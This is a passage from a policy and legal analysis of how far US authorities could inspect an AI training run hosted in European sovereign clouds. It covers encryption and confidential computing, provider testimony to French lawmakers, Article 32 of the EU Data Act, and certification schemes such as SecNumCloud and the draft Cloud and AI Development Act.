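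### Customer-held keys and confidential computing

Encryption can keep the provider from reading the contents of a run. Cloud providers already encrypt stored data, usually with keys they manage. For more control, a customer can keep a master key on its own hardware, an option that Microsoft included in its October 2026 expansion. In the usual arrangement, the cloud encrypts each file with a working key and encrypts that key with the master key. To open a file, it needs the customer's device to unlock the working key. If the customer refuses, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. But a customer who loses the master key also loses the data, as Philippe Limantour, technology director of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale.

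These keys protect data in storage, but the data must be decrypted before a chip can train on it. The German company would have to release its working keys for the whole 145 days, during which its code, data and weights would be readable in the memory of machines that Microsoft operates.

Confidential computing is meant to keep the provider from reading customers' data while it is being processed. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the operator's software cannot read. It then produces an attestation, which is a fingerprint of the software loaded there, signed with a key the chip maker built in. The customer's key device checks the fingerprint against the expected one and releases the decryption keys only if the two match. The data is then readable only inside the protected area. Limantour testified that Microsoft's system does not proceed if the software or firmware is not the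 expected version.

A training run needs the same protection on the AI chips. Nvidia introduced it with the H100. Data travels encrypted from the main processor to the chip, and the chip blocks outsiders from reading its working memory. Azure's first confidential machines with an AI chip, on general sale since 2024, have a single H100 each. Newer Nvidia chips can also encrypt the links between chips in the same server. Protecting thousands of servers that train one model is much harder because the traffic between them also needs encryption, which can slow the run.

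Even if confidential computing worked perfectly at that scale, it would hide little besides the contents. The provider would still have its account and rental records and could still meter the electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, and the power-based detection methods described earlier should still work. The network operator can also see how much traffic passes between which machines and when, though not what it contains.

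At depth 3, the provider mainly loses access to the chip's detailed performance counters, which Nvidia disables in confidential mode because they could leak information about the workload. Without them, a provider checking the German company's run against the 10²⁶ threshold would have to estimate utilisation from power draw.

AWS takes a related approach with Nitro, its own server hardware, which it says gives its operators no way to read a customer's data. Arnaud David, an AWS public-policy director, told the French deputies that the company would be technically unable to comply with an order for such data. That is a serious obstacle to depth 4, but AWS designs and updates Nitro, so the protection lasts only as long as nobody compels the company to change it. The dispute over the locked iPhone never settled whether a US court could do that.

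It is also unclear how many customers use the stronger options. The deputies asked Microsoft and AWS what share of customers hold their own keys, and neither company could tell them.

### A separate European company under US ownership

Amazon built a second cloud, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, for customers who want more separation. It opened in January 2026, with its first data centres in Germany. Amazon set up and owns the German companies that run it. AWS executives told the Assemblée nationale that it is physically and operationally isolated from the rest of AWS. Only European staff handle access to the data centres, technical support and customer service, and nobody outside the EU has operational control. The European engineers have a full copy of the source code so they can keep the service running if Europe is cut off from the rest of the world.

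The main remaining link is software. AWS makes many updates every day, and Julien Lépine, who represents AWS in France, said the local teams must be able to understand and audit what is happening.

This design moves the rental records as well as the stored data. Amazon has said that the service has its own billing and usage-metering systems, so staff in Seattle should not be able to look up the German company's chip-hours. A run of that size would be hard to keep from headquarters all the same:

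20,000 chips × 145 days × 24 hours = 69.6 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $174 million. A parent company that consolidates its subsidiaries' accounts would probably notice a payment that large, even if it never saw the invoice.

For anything more detailed, the parent would have to go through its subsidiary. Under German company law, the owner of an ordinary limited company can instruct its managers but cannot oblige them to break the law. If a US court ordered the parent to use this power, the outcome would depend on whether European law forbids the disclosure. Lépine said Amazon had made sure that German and European law would apply first, but that arrangement would not bind a US court.

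Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, was not satisfied. He asked Amazon for a written explanation to dispel any suspicion of "sovereign-washing", covering among other things what would happen if the United States told the company to stop the service.

### Local operators running American software

Some European companies license an American provider's software and run the cloud themselves, which removes the ownership link. The French defence group Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's software. Google holds 5% and has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, France's security qualification for sensitive data, in December 2025. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software and was still waiting for the same qualification in May 2026. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers Microsoft's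 technology to the German public sector.

A Google executive told the Assemblée nationale that Google places S3NS software updates on a secured quarantine server. The executive said that Thales, which has access to the source code, decides alone whether and when to install them, and that Google does not know what happens after delivery. At Bleu, according to Limantour, the operator serves, supports and bills its own customers.

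Google and Microsoft therefore have no account files, rental records or telemetry to hand over. A licensor might be able to infer total usage from its fees, but that would not identify a training run.

The United States would have to use less direct routes. It could try to make the licensor hide a reporting function in an update. The quarantine is partly meant to catch this, but Thales has to review a continuous stream of code and could miss it. The United States could also target the owners. Thales, Capgemini and SAP all do a lot of business there, which may be enough to bring them under US jurisdiction. The November 2026 remote-access rule also applies to S3NS because of its chips, but would not require it to report on the German company's run.

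Philippe Miltin, who runs the French cloud company Outscale, distinguishes legal, operational and technological dependence in his testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026). Miltin competes with the American providers, but his distinction is useful here. Having local operators run licensed software removes most of the legal and operational dependence but leaves the technological dependence. This remaining dependence is a serious problem if the United States cuts off updates, but a much smaller one if it wants to inspect a training run.

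The German company might not be able to use these services anyway. Microsoft restricts Bleu and Delos to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Disconnected installations

Azure Local is a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre, on hardware the customer buys from a reseller. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that Azure Local could operate fully disconnected. In that mode, the identity service, updates and telemetry stay on the customer's premises, according to *Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud*, a post on the technical blog schneider.im. Google also sells disconnected installations and says they are popular with defence and financial customers.

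Microsoft's expansion of 20 October 2026 mostly concerned this design. The company announced Foundry Local, which runs AI models on site, and GitHub Enterprise Local, a set of coding tools. Both can work offline. They became generally available in November, along with confidential virtual machines for Azure Local, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026). Microsoft also released a preview of a feature that lets a connected system switch to disconnected operation.

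Microsoft knows who licenses the software, and the reseller knows how much hardware it sold. Together, they could work out the maximum amount of computing the customer could do, but not what the customer actually ran. A disconnected system sends Microsoft no telemetry, while a connected one may send some, so how much Microsoft can see depends on the mode the customer chooses.

LeMagIT's *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* (2026) argues that on-site Azure leaves exposure to US law unresolved, and describes Bleu as Microsoft's only sovereign option. This criticism seems too harsh on disconnected systems when it comes to inspections, because a US order to Microsoft would give inspectors almost nothing. It is stronger for connected systems, and for the risk that the US government stops Microsoft from supplying updates.

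The table lists what the American company could obtain under each design if it tried to comply with a US order.

| Design | Depth 1: customer | Depth 2: size and length | Depth 3: live measurements | Depth 4: code, data, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency (EU Data Boundary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local control of staff access (Data Guardian) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only with approval in Europe |
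| Customer-held keys alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not from storage, but possibly from memory during the run |
| Customer-held keys with confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Power and traffic, but not detailed chip counters | No, if the hardware protection holds |
| Separate company under US ownership (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Through the subsidiary | Through the subsidiary, or roughly from group accounts | Through the subsidiary | Through the subsidiary, if Nitro and any customer-held keys allow it |
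| Local operator with US software (S3NS, Bleu, Delos) | No | Total usage of the service at most | No | No |
| Disconnected installation (Azure Local) | Yes, from the licence | A ceiling at most | No | No |

### What the providers say under oath

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, then director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate committee on public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass data it holds for schools, town halls and other public bodies to the US government without the French authorities' consent. heise's *Not sovereign* reports that he said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* translates him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data." Microsoft checks each request and can refuse one that is formally unfounded,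 but it has to comply with a valid one.

The testimony drew a strong reaction across Europe, but Carniaux was describing US law as it has stood since 2018. Truthful testimony from a lawyer for Amazon or Google would have been much the same.

*One year on*, by the senior Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, repeats the company's commitment to challenge government requests for the data of European public bodies and businesses where it has "a lawful basis" to do so. Microsoft also promises to compensate its customers' users if it discloses their data in breach of EU privacy law. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, went further in May 2026, when she told the Assemblée nationale that the company contests such requests systematically and had won a case in a US federal court against an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The written commitment to challenge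 requests is the safer guide, and it does not help a customer when Microsoft's lawyers find no lawful basis for a challenge.

Microsoft has published reports on government requests for data since 2013. De Bilbao summarized its record by saying that Microsoft had never handed over data from a European public administration, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. David said that AWS had never given the US government data belonging to a business or government outside the United States. Google's executive said that the company cooperates when a judge orders it to, and that it can publish the number of foreign-intelligence requests it receives only as a broad range, such as 0 to 500. Latombe doubted that anyone could give exact figures when some requests are secret, although David insisted that AWS's statement covers secret requests.

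Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over data once a US judge had rejected their objections. Microsoft and AWS described their safeguards but never answered yes or no, which she took to mean yes.

If the figures are right, disclosures of European business data to the US government are rare. But the figures count responses to individual requests, and an inspection mandate would apply to every large customer at once. The promises are also about customers' data, so a rule that made Microsoft report its own rental records might not trigger them, especially since Microsoft's definition of Customer Data leaves out technical settings.

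David's argument that a company can only hand over data it can technically reach is limited in the same way, because it applies to encrypted weights but not to invoices. Lépine told the same hearing that AWS bills some services by the millisecond and analyses 400 trillion network flows a day for security. A company with records like these could report a good deal at depths 2 and 3 without opening any customer files.

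### Whether the stronger designs have enough chips

Residency and Data Guardian apply to Microsoft's ordinary public cloud, so customers can use them without moving to different infrastructure. A developer that wants 20,000 chips can look for them in any of Azure's European regions. Providers do not appear to publish chip counts for services that are more separate from the public cloud, and the evidence is indirect.

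Microsoft says that Azure Local can now scale to thousands of nodes, or servers. In November it announced support for Nvidia's HGX B300 servers, which have eight AI chips each, but InfoQ reports that it gave no date. Each of these chips can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so to match the German company's cluster:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8,900 chips

8,900 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,100 servers

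Azure Local could apparently manage that many servers, but linking them into a single training cluster is a separate engineering problem. techpartner.news' *Microsoft introduces disconnected local instances of Azure, MS365 and Foundry* describes the offline AI service as a way to run finished models. The customer would also have to buy the chips, and would then have its own private data centre, which a mandate on cloud providers would not cover anyway.

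The other options look small or new. S3NS was due to add Google's AI services by the end of 2026. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud offers AI services, but it is less than a year old and began in a single country. Éric Haddad, executive chairman of the French cloud company NumSpot, told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that AI processors were "extremely rare".

For now, a developer that rents chips in Europe for a run of 10²⁶ operations will most likely use a hyperscaler's ordinary region. It may add customer-held keys, and perhaps confidential computing if that becomes practical at such a scale. Leading developers have already trained models with several times as much computing, which makes the smaller services even less likely hosts. In an ordinary region, the American parent company can see who the customer is and how large the run is, and can measure much of what the machines are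 doing.

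## The EU Data Act's safeguards against foreign government access

If the United States ordered a cloud provider to report the German company's training run, the provider would first have to check Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which restricts what providers may disclose to governments outside the EU. The Act, a 2023 law on data sharing and cloud services, has applied since 12 September 2025. Article 32 protects a customer's code and model weights fairly well but rental records much less, because a provider can still send those records to its American headquarters in the ordinary course of business. No court appears to have interpreted the article yet, and no US inspection mandate exists to test it.

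### The data it covers

Article 32 of the Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2023), covers "non-personal data held in the Union" by providers of data processing services, the Act's term for cloud services. It applies to any provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

A reserved cluster of 20,000 chips probably counts as a data processing service under the Act, though a provider might argue otherwise. The definition requires a shared, elastic pool of computing that customers can get quickly and with little help from the provider, and a five-month reservation on this scale would take a lot of negotiation. But Article 31 exempts custom-built services from only some of the Act's rules on switching providers. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), the other switching rules still apply to them, so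 they must count as data processing services.

Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's definitions. Data means "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", and non-personal data is any data that is not personal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Code and weights easily qualify as non-personal data, as do a power trace and a record of chip-hours, which represent facts about the machines. An account file contains both kinds, because the company's registered name is non-personal but its chief engineer's name and log-ins are personal.

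It is less clear whether the data has to belong to the customer. The Commission describes the article's aim as protecting customers who store their own data in the EU, and the article's rule on notice is written as if a foreign authority is asking for the customer's data. If the article covers only customers' data, it does not protect a provider's invoices and meter readings. The broader reading has more support in the text, because the Act's scope clause covers "any non-personal data" that providers hold in the EU. A court might still adopt the narrower reading, because it would also consider the article's purpose.

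The location of the data matters more in practice. The Bundesnetzagentur's *International governmental access to data*, guidance from the German regulator responsible for the Data Act, excludes data held outside the EU from Article 32. The Commission adds that the article does not cover transfers between businesses or inside one. A Frankfurt subsidiary can therefore send its monthly chip-hour figures to its parent in Seattle for billing, and the parent can report them to the US government from its own copy. The German regulator's reading fits the text better than the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, which says that EU protection "travels with any data transferred outside the EU", because Article 32 contains no mechanism for this.

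A parent company that began collecting live power readings from Frankfurt only because of a US mandate would be in a weaker position, because the new data feed would be hard to describe as ordinary business. Article 32 requires providers to prevent foreign governments from getting data unlawfully, as well as to check their requests.

### The duty to prevent access

Paragraph 1 requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures, including contracts" to prevent governmental access that would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. Recital 102, an explanatory note reproduced with the article in Hannes Snellman's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, gives encryption, frequent audits, security certification and changes in company policy as examples. The duty applies before any order arrives, so a provider that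 expected a US mandate would have to plan for it when designing its European service. However, the paragraph requires adequate measures rather than a guarantee, so a provider could argue that customer-held keys and a policy of contesting orders are enough.

Article 32 applies only if another EU or national law would forbid the disclosure, so it does not make any data secret by itself. Recital 101 lists the likely grounds for such a conflict between laws: fundamental rights, national security and defence, trade secrets, intellectual property, and contractual promises of confidentiality.

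For a commercial training run, the obvious candidate is trade-secrets law. A 2016 EU directive protects information that is secret and valuable because it is secret, provided its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. The code and weights of an unreleased model should meet that test. Detailed telemetry might too, because traffic between machines can reveal how the developer splits a model across its chips. The total size of the run is harder to classify, because competitors would like to know it but outsiders can often estimate it once the model is on sale. The directive allows disclosures that EU or national law requires, but that exception would not cover a US mandate.

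The provider's best reply is that its contract allows the disclosure. Germany's trade-secrets law also permits disclosures that a contract allows, and cloud contracts often have a clause for government orders. In the contract addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS promises to keep content and customer-created metadata in the EU except as the customer instructs or as necessary "to comply with a valid and binding order of a governmental body". A provider could argue that its customer accepted this risk, so disclosure breaches no confidence and creates no conflict for Article 32 to prevent. The customer could answer that an order contrary to EU law is not valid in the EU, and that Article 32 lists contracts among the measures that prevent access, so a provider should not be able to use one to escape the duty. The customer seems to have the better argument for weights and code. However,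 the provider may not have promised to keep rental records confidential, since Microsoft's definition of Customer Data leaves out technical settings.

The conflict would be clearer if the German company were training a model for the armed forces, because a customer cannot waive a state's defence interests. Officials might also regard any run of 10²⁶ operations as strategically important. Article 32 leaves room for that view because it does not define "national security or defence interests".

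### Orders with and without an international agreement

Under paragraph 2, an order from a foreign court or administrative authority can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. The United States has such agreements with both the EU and Germany, but they are for criminal matters. A US prosecutor investigating an unlicensed rental of chips could use them, but the Commerce Department could not use them to collect reports on every large training run. In any case, a US court can penalise the American parent company at home without asking a German court to recognise its order.

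Without an agreement, the provider must turn to paragraph 3. If compliance would risk a conflict with EU or national law, it may disclose the data only where the foreign legal system satisfies three conditions:

- It requires the order to give reasons, explain its proportionality and be specific.
- A court there can review the provider's reasoned objection.
- That court has the power to take due account of interests that EU or national law protects.

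Lawyers could disagree about whether a general reporting rule falls under this procedure. Paragraphs 2 and 3 refer to a "decision", and paragraph 3 to its "addressee", while a US regulation requiring reports from all cloud providers looks more like legislation. But Recital 101 begins with foreign "laws, regulations and other legal acts" that aim to give governments direct access to data in the EU, so the drafters had general rules in mind. Commerce would also eventually have to enforce its rule, and a letter demanding the German company's records would be a decision on either reading.

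A provider would gain little by showing that the US rule is not a decision. Paragraph 1 would still apply, because it covers any governmental access that conflicts with EU law, and the provider would lose the option under paragraph 3 to disclose lawfully despite the conflict.

The requirement that an order be "specific in character" is the largest obstacle to a mandate covering every training run above a threshold. The article's example of a specific order is one with "a sufficient link to certain suspected persons or infringements", and a threshold rule doesn't identify any suspected person or infringement. The US government could reply that this is only an example, and that a rule limited to runs above 10²⁶ operations, with a short list of facts to report, is precise and affects few customers. No court has decided the point. The stricter reading is more convincing, because if precise wording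 were enough, even a rule that applied to everyone could qualify, and the condition would exclude very little.

The result would also depend on the route the US government chose. The table shows how the conditions apply to an existing power and two hypothetical mandates.

| Condition | CLOUD Act warrant (existing power) | General reporting rule under emergency powers (hypothetical) | Telemetry as a condition of an export licence (hypothetical) |
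|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and proportionality | Probably met, since a judge must find probable cause | Reasons probably, proportionality uncertain | Uncertain |
| Specific | Yes, it names an account | Probably not | Arguable, since a licence names a data centre but the condition would cover all its large customers |
| Court review of the objection | Yes | Probably | Probably not, because most BIS decisions are exempt from ordinary review |
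| Court can weigh interests protected by EU law | Arguably | Doubtful | Doubtful |

An operator that applies for a licence and accepts its terms has in a sense volunteered, so the licence condition might not count as a decision "requiring" it to hand over data. Paragraph 1 would still forbid access that conflicts with EU law.

Article 32 barely protects records already at the American headquarters, so US officials could improve their chances by first using those records to identify large runs, then issuing a separate, reasoned order for the telemetry of each run that concerned them.

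### A month for an opinion

A provider in doubt can ask the national body responsible for international legal cooperation for an opinion on whether an order meets the conditions. The European Commission lists the Bundesjustizamt (Federal Office of Justice) as Germany's central contact for these requests, and the Bundesnetzagentur helps providers obtain the opinion. A provider may ask if it thinks the order may involve trade secrets or other sensitive commercial data, and must ask if it thinks the order may affect the national security or defence interests of the EU or a member state. The Bundesnetzagentur regards opinions on commercial data as non-binding and those on security or defence as binding.

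If the national body finds that the order fails the conditions, or does not reply within a month, the provider "may reject" the request. Paragraph 3 allows disclosure only when the order meets the conditions, so a provider would run a serious risk by treating silence as permission, even though "may" suggests a choice.

This timetable would fit badly with a mandate like the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which gave providers 15 days to report a training run. A provider that asked for an opinion on the first day could still be waiting two weeks after the American deadline. Continuous telemetry would be even harder to accommodate, because the provider would need an opinion on the whole programme before the first reading left Frankfurt, and the article's procedure deals with individual decisions.

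Even for a lawful order, paragraph 4 limits the disclosure to the minimum that a reasonable interpretation of the request allows. Suppose the order asks whether the German company's run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The provider could calculate a total from utilisation readings and send only that figure. The power-based detection method described earlier takes two readings a second, so the underlying record would be far larger:

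145 days × 86,400 seconds × 2 ≈ 25 million readings

The limit does less for the customer if the order expressly demands the full trace, because then the minimum is the trace.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to inform the customer before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is still necessary for the investigation to work. An investigation into smuggled chips would probably qualify for this exception, but a general safety inspection would not, so the German company would learn of each report for such an inspection in advance. The exception does not explicitly cover intelligence gathering, so a secret order under Section 702 could leave the provider unable to obey both laws.

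Article 32 applies only to foreign governments. It would not prevent German or EU officials from inspecting the same run, though they would need a legal basis of their own.

### What the providers publish

Article 28 requires cloud providers to publish the jurisdiction that governs each service's infrastructure and a general description of how they prevent unlawful foreign access. Their contracts must list the web pages with this information. A weakness of the wording is that it refers to jurisdiction over the infrastructure, not over the company, so a provider could truthfully answer "Germany" for a data centre in Frankfurt without mentioning that its parent is American.

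Google's terms are a little broader. According to Google Cloud's *EU Data Act*, a guide to its contracts, they direct customers to web pages on the jurisdictions to which Google's infrastructure "is or may be subject". Specified parts of the customer's agreement describe Google's protective measures.

In *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) also describes its Nitro hardware and customer-held keys, and explains what it does when it receives an order for data. AWS tries to redirect the authorities to the customer and challenges requests that are too broad or conflict with EU law. If it still has to comply, it discloses only the minimum. AWS also cites a May 2023 US Justice Department policy that requires prosecutors to get approval from the department's international office before they seek an order for evidence they know to be abroad. These commitments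 mostly concern customers' content, and AWS's record of no disclosures from outside the United States covers only content.

Microsoft tells customers that an Irish company owns all its European data-centre entities, and that a board of exclusively European nationals has governed their operations since June 2025. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* says that US law allows no "indiscriminate or bulk access" to data. This is correct for the CLOUD Act but would not be true under an inspection mandate.

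None of these Amazon and Microsoft documents is presented as an Article 28 notice. The Polish provider Oktawave's *Information on the Data Act* does cite the article in its heading. A customer will learn little from any of these documents about whether a provider would report a training run, because they do not discuss rental records or telemetry in those terms.

### Personal data and the EU blocking statute

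Training data collected from the web nearly always includes personal data, so the GDPR covers its disclosure to a foreign government. Its Article 48 resembles Article 32(2) of the Data Act. TechInformed summarises it as allowing an order from a foreign court to have effect in the EU only under an international agreement. Article 48 still leaves open other legal grounds for a transfer, including important reasons of public interest. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, notes in *Data transfers in the data strategy* (2022) that EU or national law must recognise that interest, so an American interest in AI safety would not be enough by itself. DIGITALEUROPE adds that the GDPR generally governs mixed datasets, which would include most training data. The GDPR may also apply to some model weights, since the EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal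 data is not automatically anonymous. Renting from an American provider does not in itself breach these rules. AWS argues, citing German authorities and courts, that the theoretical possibility of a foreign order does not count as a transfer. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 is a stronger instrument against foreign laws, but it does not currently apply here. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them recover damages that those laws cause. The annex consists of US sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and does not include the CLOUD Act or the export-control rules on chips. The Commission could add a US inspection law without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objected. The statute would then bind a provider's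 German subsidiary, because it covers companies incorporated in the EU. It would not bind the parent in Seattle, which could still report whatever it already held.

### Enforcement and the pending amendments

Member states enforce the Data Act and set the penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Commission mainly coordinates. A customer that suspects an unlawful disclosure can complain to the authority in its own country, which for the German company is the Bundesnetzagentur.

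The fines are likely to be small for a hyperscaler. Data protection authorities can impose GDPR-sized fines for breaches of some chapters of the Data Act, but not for breaches of the chapter containing Article 32. The German government's 2025 bill to enforce the Act capped most fines at €500,000 or less, whereas the German company would pay its provider about $174 million for the run at the price assumed earlier. The provider may therefore worry less about the regulator than about the customer, which could sue for breach of contract or take its next run elsewhere. Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the breach, and a German regulator might never learn of a report that headquarters sent from its own files.

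The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The 2023 text applies until Parliament and the Council agree on the changes and they take effect. The proposal would fold several other data laws into the Act, but Osborne Clarke's markup shows no change to the clause that sets the scope of Article 32. The most relevant addition is a definition of "access", which the Act currently lacks, as using data "without necessarily implying the transmission or downloading" of it. This would settle one possible dispute about inspections, because officials who watched live telemetry on a screen, or ran a query and took away only the result, would have had access to the data even though they copied none of it.

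### Providers caught between two laws

Industry groups opposed these rules from the start. In 2022 DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to remove them from the draft Data Act, warning that without an agreement between the EU and the United States, American requests would force providers to break EU law. It also said that unilateral EU rules might push some European companies out of the American market, because US law also applies to them there. DOT Europe's *EU Data Act Joint Industry Concerns* (2023), a paper by several industry groups, objected that companies cannot identify conflicts of laws by themselves, because they would have to compare a foreign country's access laws and constitution with EU and national rules on everything from trade secrets to defence.

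The Commission replies that the rules make the process more certain. They give providers a list of conditions to check, which a national body can help to apply, and they do not prohibit data from crossing borders. The Commission has also promised guidelines on the conditions. This is a fair reply to DOT Europe, at least for an order about one customer. It does not answer DIGITALEUROPE's complaint, because the US order would still stand whatever opinion a German body gave.

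An inspection mandate would undercut another of DIGITALEUROPE's arguments, that Article 32 added very little to the GDPR. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations, which look for people, so the data they seek is almost always personal and the GDPR already protects it. An inspector of training runs would want chip-hours, power readings and perhaps weights, and could often do without personal data. The GDPR would give the German company little protection for such records, which leaves Article 32 as the main EU rule that could keep them from the US government.

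## European certification and procurement rules on exposure to foreign law

Article 32 of the Data Act applies once a foreign government wants data, while European certification and procurement rules apply earlier, when a customer chooses a provider. Under these rules, a cloud service earns a certificate or qualifies for public contracts only if its operator is sufficiently free of foreign legal demands. France already runs such a scheme, SecNumCloud. An EU-wide certificate has stalled, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a separate set of sovereignty grades in its Cloud and AI Development Act. None of these schemes forbids a provider from reporting a training run to the US government, but one that did could lose its certificate and some public customers.

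### SecNumCloud

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards its SecNumCloud qualification to individual cloud services. The current rulebook, version 3.2 of March 2022, has about 360 requirements, most of them for ordinary security measures such as access control and encryption. An approved evaluation firm audits the service, and ANSSI then decides whether to qualify it. A qualification lasts up to three years, with yearly checks.

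The part of the rulebook on non-European law requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. Companies from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital or voting rights individually, and no more than 39% collectively. Google's 5% stake in S3NS is well within the individual limit. A qualified provider may use a foreign supplier, as S3NS does, but the supplier must have no technical means of obtaining the customers' data.

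The rulebook defines that data broadly, to include technical data about customers, such as user identities and infrastructure logs, as well as the files they upload. Microsoft's definition of Customer Data, by contrast, leaves out technical settings. SecNumCloud therefore gives some protection against inspection at depths 1 to 3, where most sovereign services are weak, but it does not exempt the chips from US export rules.

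A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies to protect their most sensitive cloud data from foreign governments. In practice, they usually do this by choosing a SecNumCloud service. Private companies can choose one but don't have to.

### The stalled EU certificate

In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a common certificate for cloud services, known as the EUCS. France wanted the certificate's highest level to include ownership limits like SecNumCloud's, and for a time the drafts included them. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that this would shut out American providers. A 2024 draft dropped the limits, and companies including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom protested. The EU has still not adopted the certificate.

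The European Commission now wants to resume work on the EUCS but limit it to technical security, leaving ownership and foreign law to the Cloud and AI Development Act. This may help the EUCS, because governments could agree on encryption standards without first settling whether Amazon counts as sovereign. But the argument over sovereignty would move to the new Act.

### Four Union assurance levels

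The draft Act creates four grades of cloud sovereignty, called Union assurance levels, and lists their criteria in Annex II. Two law-firm guides summarise the criteria. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) covers the lower levels, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* covers the upper ones.

| Level | Main criteria on foreign exposure | Who assesses the service first | Open to a US-owned service? |
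|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited vulnerabilities to a foreign authority | The provider itself | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well; measures against foreign access to customer data and against exposure to foreign trade controls | An independent auditor | Possibly |
| 3 | Staff generally EU citizens; no foreign control of the provider or relevant subcontractors, except from approved countries | An independent auditor | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
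| 4 | Sensitive data only in the EU; no foreign control, without exception; effective control over critical software | An independent auditor | No |

The criteria are cumulative, so a service that fails a level 1 requirement cannot reach any higher level. After the first assessment, a national authority examines the evidence and the other member states have 60 days to object. Small and medium-sized providers skip this step at level 1. From level 2 upwards, the provider chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor must review the result every year.

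The draft defines foreign control as decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies, while SecNumCloud uses fixed ownership percentages. A provider with a passive American shareholder holding 30% would fail SecNumCloud but might reach the draft's level 3. A provider whose American investor held only 10% but could block major decisions might pass SecNumCloud but fail to reach level 3.

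In recital 48 of the draft, the Commission concludes that the tailored sovereign services on sale today "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign law still reaches them and a foreign government could still disrupt them. This criticism fits Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, under which the American parent can still inspect at every depth, but it is too sweeping if it includes S3NS and Bleu, whose American software suppliers hold no customer records to hand over.

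### Where an inspection mandate would conflict with the criteria

The level 1 clause on vulnerabilities concerns software flaws that no attacker is known to have used. A government that learns of such a flaw before the software's maker fixes it can use it to break into systems. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report new flaws to the government within two days, and the clause seems aimed at laws of that kind.

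A US duty to report chip-hours or power readings would not breach the guarantee. A mandate at depth 4 might, if it covered AI models that find software flaws and required the provider to pass on the flaws those models found. The provider could then no longer give the guarantee and would lose access to all four levels. Under an ordinary mandate at depths 1 to 3, the provider would probably keep access to level 1. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes this level as broadly achievable because it depends mainly on where the data and machines are.

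Level 2 is more vulnerable. It requires measures against foreign access to customer data, which plainly includes code and weights but may not include a provider's own rental records. The same uncertainty about what counts as customer data weakens Article 32. If auditors read "customer data" narrowly, a provider could report the size of every large run to the US government and keep its recognition. The Commission could close that gap without a new law, because the draft lets it amend Annex II by delegated act (a rule it adopts itself, which Parliament or the Council can block) and requires a review at least every 18 months.

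The clause on foreign trade controls raises a problem even without an inspection mandate, because even a wholly European provider cannot remove US export jurisdiction from its chips. If auditors demanded complete immunity, almost no service with modern AI chips would qualify, so they will probably accept partial immunity.

If the United States made telemetry a condition of its export licences, a provider in Frankfurt that accepted it would be giving a foreign government live measurements of its customers because of a foreign trade control. That would engage both level 2 clauses. Even an all-European provider at level 4 could lose its recognition this way, because level 4 providers must also meet the level 2 criteria.

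Subcontractors are another weak point. The European cloud trade body CISPE, in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, warns that a European reseller could hold the contract, pass the criteria and resell a foreign-controlled company's service at levels 2 to 4. CISPE reads the draft as allowing this if the foreign subcontractor has no direct access to sensitive data. CISPE has a commercial interest in keeping American companies out, but the gap would be serious for inspections, because a subcontractor that rented out encrypted machines would still have the rental records and could meter the power.

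### Approved countries

Level 3 has an exception for providers controlled from countries that the Commission approves. Article 18 of the draft sets six conditions, and a country must meet all of them:

- It has a relevant EU decision that it protects personal data adequately.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with the Data Act's conditions for lawful access to non-personal data.
- It cannot compel the provider to degrade or stop a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
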